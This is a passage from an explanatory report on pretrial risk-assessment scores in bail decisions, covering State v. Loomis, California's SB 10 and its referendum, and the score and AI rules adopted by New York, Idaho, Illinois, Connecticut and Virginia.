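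To estimate the effect of bail, the researchers must assume that, among defendants whose files contain the same information, the judge's choice is unrelated to how the defendants would behave. This is plausible in Utah, where judges decided from paper files and the researchers had copies of everything in them, including the officers' written accounts. It would be much less plausible where judges question defendants in person. The researchers also restrict how the costs can combine, because otherwise they could not determine the best decision from the data.

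The paper offers a way to evaluate decisions, not a triage score that a court could use. Such a score may also identify few people. In Dane County, researchers estimated that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of arrestees.

### What courts have said about scores

The best-known ruling on risk scores concerns sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a vehicle without the owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. Prosecutors said he was the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and cited a COMPAS report that rated him high risk, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

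In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge a risk score whose formula was a trade secret, and that the score described a group rather than him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. It reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge and could check its 21 questions and answers, such as how many times police had arrested him. The court said he could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

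This is only a partial answer, because Loomis could check that the report had his number of arrests right, but could not find out how much each arrest counted or whether that weight was sensible. The court didn't decide whether COMPAS was reliable enough to be used as evidence at trial, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

The court did limit how judges may use such scores. A score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision. If it were decisive, the court wrote, a defendant could object that the sentence was not individualized. Reports containing a COMPAS score must warn judges of four things:

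- The company has kept the weights secret.
- Nobody had yet validated the instrument on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Instruments need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court replied that including sex made the instrument more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the court stressed that the judge had used the score only to "corroborate" a sentence he would have imposed anyway. Such a claim is difficult for a defendant to disprove. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

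*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts, and people awaiting trial have a stronger claim to liberty than people who have pleaded guilty. The secrecy argument has little force against the PSA because its formula is public. But the demand for an individual decision applies at least as strongly to bail. At a detention hearing, a defense lawyer can point out that most people with the same flag are not arrested for violence while on release.

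Lawsuits over New Jersey's reform have not settled how much weight judges may give a risk score. In *Holland v. Rosen* (2018), a defendant on home detention and a company that underwrites bail bonds argued that the Constitution gives defendants a right to have judges consider money bail. A federal appeals court found no such right. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the PSA's funder under the state's product liability law after her son was shot dead, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released days earlier. The same appeals court rejected her claim because the PSA is not a "product" under that law, so it did not have to decide whether the PSA was defective.

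## What have state lawmakers done about scores?

Since 2017, state lawmakers have given risk scores different roles. California passed a law in 2018 that would have made every court use them in place of money bail, but voters rejected it before it took effect. New York and Idaho let courts keep using scores under new rules. Illinois abolished money bail and left scores optional.

| | California's SB 10 (never took effect) | New York (2019) | Idaho (2019) | Illinois (in force since 2023) |
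|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money bail | Abolished | Limited | Not addressed | Abolished |
| Must courts use an instrument? | Yes | No | No | No |
| May the score forecast new crime? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of a high score | No release before arraignment | None specified | None specified | Can't be the sole reason for jail |

### California's three categories

California Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 10 on August 28, 2018. The law would have sorted most arrested people into low, medium and high risk with the help of a validated instrument. Its full text appears in the California Attorney General's *Request for Title and Summary for Proposed Referendum* (2018).

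Most people arrested for misdemeanors would have gone home within 12 hours of booking without being scored. Staff would have scored everyone else. They would have had to release most low-risk people on their own recognizance, normally within 24 hours, without asking a judge. Each county's court would have written its own rule for medium-risk people. High-risk people would have had to stay in jail until arraignment, the hearing where a defendant formally hears the charges, and a judge couldn't have released them sooner.

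Staff also could not release some people early, regardless of their scores. These included anyone with another case pending, even for a misdemeanor. The 21-year-old arrested for theft in the earlier example had a pending charge, so staff could not have released him. If that charge was a felony, a judge could not have released him before arraignment either.

At arraignment, the judge had to release the defendant unless prosecutors asked for preventive detention. They could ask if the charge involved violence, for example, or if they had "substantial reason to believe" that no release conditions would work. A hearing with a defense lawyer would follow within three court days, and the judge needed clear and convincing evidence to detain. But the law presumed that no conditions would be enough for people charged with violent felonies, or for high-risk defendants who also met another criterion,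 such as being on formal probation.

### Why civil rights groups turned against SB 10

The ACLU sponsored the original bill to reduce detention and end commercial bail, according to the ACLU of Northern California. After legislators rewrote the bill in 2018, the ACLU's California affiliates opposed it. In a statement published by the ACLU of Southern California, they objected to "an overly broad presumption of preventative detention" and said the bill was not guaranteed to substantially reduce the number of people in jail.

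Human Rights Watch (2018) went further, telling a legislator that the bill would "massively increase" preventive detention. Like the signers of the July 2018 statement, it argued that where to draw the line for "high risk" is a policy choice. The enacted law would have left that choice, for the whole state, to a panel of four experts and three judicial officers chosen by the state's chief justice. Human Rights Watch also warned that everyone labeled high risk would face a presumption of detention. In the final law, the label triggered that presumption only in combination with another fact about the defendant.

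Nobody can check the prediction about detention, because SB 10 never took effect. The law made many people eligible for detention, and its catch-all ground wasn't limited to particular charges. But California's judges were already jailing many people awaiting trial or sentencing on bail they couldn't pay, about 46,000 according to the law's supporters. *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020), by Human Rights Watch, describes California counties where 70 to 90 percent of people accused of misdemeanors and low-level felonies pleaded guilty to get out before their first possible trial date. The group expected judges to keep up the pressure to plead guilty by ordering detention instead of setting bail.

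The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which funded the PSA, praised SB 10 for ending money bail and requiring risk assessment, but feared that the broad scope for detention "could swallow the bill's good intentions."

After the law passed, California's Judicial Council drafted rules that would require courts to give scores "significant weight". Upturn, the Leadership Conference and several other groups objected in a letter by Koepke, *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*. They said a judge deciding on detention must ask how risky a defendant would be under the best available conditions, such as reminders, services or supervision. Instruments estimate the defendant's risk without any of these. The groups concluded that a score could support release or help a judge choose conditions, but could not justify jail. They added that New Jersey's Supreme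 Court had recently decided to revise a rule under which a recommendation against release could by itself overcome the presumption of release.

### The bail industry's referendum

In California, opponents of a new law can put it to a statewide vote by collecting enough signatures, and the law is on hold until then. A lawyer filed papers to start this process against SB 10 the day after Brown signed it. Jeff Clayton, head of the American Bail Coalition, an industry group, had called a political consultant in Sacramento when the law passed. The consultant told him that bail companies should copy the plastics industry, which had forced a vote on the state's bag ban (Rosenhall, *Corporations Don't Like A Law?*).

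An executive at Triton, a large bail company owned mostly by a private-equity firm, said the law "would wipe out the bail industry in California." Triton gave almost $800,000 of the first $2.5 million for the repeal effort, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The big spenders behind the effort to repeal California's bail reform* (2018). Its companies had put up about $700 million in bail in the state the year before, which would have brought in about $70 million at the usual fee of 10 percent.

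The campaign needed 365,880 signatures and paid petition workers around San Diego $3.25 for each one. It turned in more than 576,745, as KQED reported in *Referendum to Block Bail Law Appears Headed for Ballot*. SB 10 was due to start in October 2019, but the petition put it on hold until the vote in November 2020, so bail companies gained 13 months of business whatever the result.

In the official voter guide, opponents of the measure, Proposition 25, called bail a constitutional right and said it makes defendants come to court. They also warned that the new system would cost counties hundreds of millions of dollars a year and slow the courts. Supporters answered that jailing people who can't afford bail already cost taxpayers $5 million a day. The California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 25* page prints both sides and notes that no official agency checked the arguments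 for accuracy.

The opponents emphasized racial bias most. They called the instruments "computer-based profiling", and Alice Huffman, president of the NAACP's state conference, wrote that such models had been "proven to hurt communities of color." Her fellow signers included the head of a crime victims' group, and the guide quoted a sheriff who said the measure would endanger the public. The campaign therefore told some voters that using scores would put too many people in jail, and others that it would free too many. One petition worker asked shoppers whether they had a minute "to keep dangerous criminals in jail". Clayton told the same newspaper that under the new law, "They're going to lock everyone up."

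In *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible*, Clayton (2020) made the industry's fullest case against scores two months before the vote, citing ProPublica's investigation and the Pretrial Justice Institute's reversal. Among other sound points, he objected to instruments that ask whether a defendant owns a home or has a phone. But some of his claims were wrong. He wrote that scoring people by ZIP code is "exactly how the algorithms work", although the PSA doesn't use neighborhood.

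Clayton's best argument was that supporters had changed their defense of scores. They had first promoted scores as science that would correct judges' biases. When critics found bias in the scores, supporters replied that judges could ignore them. Clayton took this as an admission that scores are not scientific and could never replace money bail. The reply doesn't show that scores are unscientific, since a weather forecast can be accurate even if nobody has to act on it. His point about replacing money bail is stronger, because judges in Kentucky kept using it despite the scores. But none of this supports money bail, which has racial disparities of its own and, under a bail schedule, doesn't consider the individual either.

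Civil rights groups disagreed about whether to join the bail industry in opposing the measure. Human Rights Watch urged a "no" vote. The ACLU of Northern California stayed neutral and said it would "never support any effort to keep the predatory bail industry in business". California's association of criminal defense lawyers had opposed SB 10 in the legislature, where its president, Eric Schweitzer, objected that the bill expanded the group of people who could be held without bail (Los Angeles Times, *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system*, 2020).

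The privacy group EPIC reports in *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) that bail companies spent $11 million on the campaign and 56 percent of voters rejected the law. It is hard to say how many were voting against scores, because some wanted to keep money bail and others wanted a reform with less detention. Senator Robert Hertzberg, who wrote SB 10, also blamed the measure's place at the bottom of the ballot and confusion about what "yes" and "no" meant (KTVU, *California retains cash bail, rejects punishment rollbacks*).

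Even after the vote, many California counties still use scores alongside money bail. Moore and colleagues note that a 2019 state law requires an audit of pretrial instruments every three years. The state's Supreme Court later limited money bail on constitutional grounds, without requiring a score.

### New York and Idaho set rules for instruments

New York's 2019 reform ended money bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. Judges decide on release for those charges without setting bail, so the legislature didn't need a risk score to sort the defendants first. The state's defenders had asked for something close to this in 2017.

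New York's law lets courts consider a score only if it predicts whether someone will come to court, and bars them from basing release on future dangerousness, according to a summary by the Center for Court Innovation (2019). Judges there should therefore never see an equivalent of the PSA's rearrest score or violence flag. This limit also avoids much of the problem with arrest data.

The New York State Senate's *Pretrial services agencies* (2020) lists the conditions for using a risk instrument. A defendant can get a copy of any instrument used in the case by asking in writing, and anyone can get the blank form. Researchers must validate the instrument regularly, and the public can request their studies and data, with personal details removed. The results must also be "free from discrimination" by race, sex or any other protected class, but the section doesn't define this. Common tests of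 fairness conflict, so a county and a defense lawyer could each cite a respectable test and reach opposite conclusions.

Idaho's legislature faced the same question and dropped it. The first version of its *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned every pretrial instrument until testing showed it was "free of bias". An instrument had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for protected and unprotected groups, with a balanced rate of error. The first phrase may mean that a high-risk label must correspond to the same rearrest rate in each group, and the second that false positive and false negative rates must be equal across groups. If so, the bill required a combination that Chouldechova proved impossible when the groups' overall rearrest rates differ, and it would have banned nearly every instrument in use.

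The final version, *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), has no test for bias and concentrates on openness:

- Anyone may inspect and test the data and documents used to build or validate an instrument.
- A defendant may review all the calculations behind his or her own score.
- Nobody who builds or uses an instrument may withhold these materials in a lawsuit or prosecution by claiming a trade secret.

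EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) describes the Idaho law as the first state law of its kind. The law would have helped someone in Eric Loomis's position, who could check the facts in his COMPAS report but not how much each one counted toward his score. But it doesn't require anyone to validate an instrument or limit how far a judge may rely on it, so a defendant could still go to jail because of a bad formula, even after learning how it works.

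### Illinois without money bail

Illinois is the main test of whether a state can abolish money bail without making scores decisive. Its Pretrial Fairness Act took effect on September 18, 2023. Police must cite rather than arrest most people accused of minor offenses. Judges can detain a defendant only if the law lists the charge as detainable and prosecutors petition for detention. At the hearing, prosecutors must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant very probably committed the crime, that he or she is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no release conditions would be enough.

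Illinois law gives risk instruments a small role. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release*, a court may, but need not, use a regularly validated instrument to help choose release conditions. If it does, the defense must receive the scoring system and can challenge the instrument's validity. According to the advocates' summary *Key Accomplishments of the Pretrial Fairness Act* (2023), a score can't be the sole basis for jailing someone. The legislature also told the state's Supreme Court to consider creating a statewide instrument that doesn't discriminate by race, gender, education, income or neighborhood (FindLaw, *Statewide risk-assessment tool*).

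Failure-to-appear scores are less relevant under the law because prosecutors must show "willful flight", meaning deliberate conduct to avoid prosecution, and a single missed court date doesn't count.

*Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, Loyola University Chicago, 2025) reports that in the PFA's first year, average jail populations fell by 14 percent in Cook and other urban counties and by 25 percent in rural ones. Most of the drop came in the first few months.

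By July 2025, much of the fall had reversed. The statewide pretrial jail population was still lower than before the law, but in Cook, Lake, Kane and a few other large counties it was higher. The researchers can't yet say why. Arrests, prosecutors' policies and judges' readiness to grant petitions all vary by county. Court staff told them that more people were going to jail for breaking the conditions of their release. The law sets a very high bar for detaining someone at the start of a case but a much lower one for jailing them later. Missing a hearing, for example, can bring up to 30 days in jail. Such violations build up over time, which would be consistent with the jail population falling and then rising.

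Supervision grew even more. The combined number of people in jail before trial or under pretrial supervision rose by 17 percent between July 2023 and July 2025. In rural counties, the number under supervision more than doubled. Olson and colleagues think the main cause was a new state agency that offers supervision in counties that previously had none, where judges could only release people or set bail. Civil rights groups had warned that scores would lead to more supervision, but in Illinois it grew when it became available in more counties, under a law that doesn't require scores.

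The feared rise in missed court dates did not appear in the first year. *A year after end of cash bail* (Hancock, 2024) reported no change in the rate, while the Daily Herald's *What's happened to crime rates, court-skipping since cash bail went away?* reported a decline. Both drew on Loyola's research. Crime also fell, but this is weak evidence for or against the law, because statewide crime depends on much more than people awaiting trial and doesn't show how often released defendants were rearrested.

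In May and June 2025, more than 50 volunteers observed detention hearings in Chicago for the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice, which had campaigned for the law. *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that judges jailed 74 percent of the people whom prosecutors asked to detain. About 30 percent of defendants had low PSA scores, and judges ordered jail or electronic monitoring for four-fifths of them.

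Segal and colleagues conclude that judges don't seem to take the scores into account. That may be right, but the figures cover only cases where prosecutors wanted detention, so the low-scoring defendants in them are not typical of people with low scores. More than two-thirds of the hearings involved someone accused of illegally possessing a gun without using it. The PSA mostly leaves out the current charge, which judges are required by law to consider. A judge who jails a low-scoring defendant over a gun could be ignoring good evidence or responding to a fact the formula leaves out.

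The same results have led people to opposite proposals. Burns, in a law journal note, argues that Illinois relies too heavily on categories of charges and should require judges to use risk assessment. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5249* (2026), a Republican bill from February, would require judges who refuse to detain someone to explain in writing why that person is not a threat. The state would also collect data on how many petitions each judge grants and denies. Publishing these counts could add to the pressure on judges to detain people.

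### Connecticut and missed court dates

Connecticut made a smaller change in 2017, when it ended cash bail for misdemeanors, with exceptions for domestic violence and for defendants whom a judge considers dangerous or likely to flee. Whiting (2026), in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, reports figures from the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform group. The state held just under 4,000 people before trial in an average month in 2016, 3,600 in 2019 and 3,500 in June 2026. These figures are counts of people, not rates. They fell by roughly an eighth from 2016 to 2026, but have changed very little since 2019.

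Vera's researchers blame high bail and long stays. The median bail in Connecticut is $50,000, compared with about $5,000 in the other places they studied, and the median stay is 42 days. Because the reform covered only misdemeanors, it did little for people charged with felonies. People charged with Class D felonies, a lower-level class that includes some assault and weapons charges, make up 21 percent of those held.

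The average daily number of people jailed on charges of failing to appear in court rose from 180 in 2019 to 311 in 2026. Bail was above $5,000 in 86 percent of these cases.

Courts can prevent some missed court dates without scoring anyone. In New York City, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah tested text message reminders on people with summonses for low-level offenses, and reported in 2020 that the messages cut missed court dates by 21 percent. Alex Chohlas-Wood and colleagues later ran a randomized trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Judges issued warrants for missed court dates against 12.1 percent of clients who got no automated reminders and 9.7 percent of those who got them. The reminders also reduced the share of clients jailed for missing court from 6.6 to 5.2 percent.

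Reminders are cheap enough to send to everyone, so a court doesn't need to know who is most likely to forget. They also make older scores less accurate, because an instrument built on data from before a court sent reminders will overestimate the chance that people miss court now, as Koepke pointed out in the letter. But reminders don't reduce the risk of violence, which has driven most recent legislation.

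### New limits on release, and on AI

Several states have recently made release harder. In August 2025, a man on pretrial release was accused of killing Iryna Zarutska on a train in Charlotte, North Carolina. A magistrate had released him months earlier on a written promise to return to court. The legislature responded with a law, named after her, that abolished release on a written promise and requires secured bail or stricter conditions for many people charged with violent crimes. It did so despite MDRC's finding that releasing more people on recognizance in Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, had led to no increase in new charges.

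In November 2025, Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to deny bail for murder and certain other serious felonies if prosecutors prove that release conditions would not be enough. Indiana's amendment followed a year later. Like Illinois, both states use charges and hearings to decide who can be detained, but they do so to hold more people.

Scores still have supporters in state politics. A bill introduced in the New York Legislature in January 2025 would create an approved instrument that assesses a defendant's danger to the community as well as the risk of missing court. This would reverse the choice the state made in 2019. In its October 2026 advice to states, the R Street Institute suggests combining scores with authority for pretrial or jail staff to release eligible people before they see a judge. SB 10 would have allowed such releases for low-risk Californians.

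Since July 2025, Virginia law has required a judge or other responsible official to make every decision about pretrial detention or release. Officials may use a recommendation from an AI tool, but defendants can challenge it on any ground the law allows. Such a rule would change little in most courts, because a judge already makes the decision after seeing the score. It would matter more under a system like SB 10, where a high-risk label alone could keep someone in jail until arraignment.

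Whether a law on AI covers a checklist like the PSA depends on how legislators define AI. Moore and colleagues note that some states write their rules for "automated decision systems", which include simple formulas as well as machine learning. A narrower definition could exclude most of the instruments that courts use.
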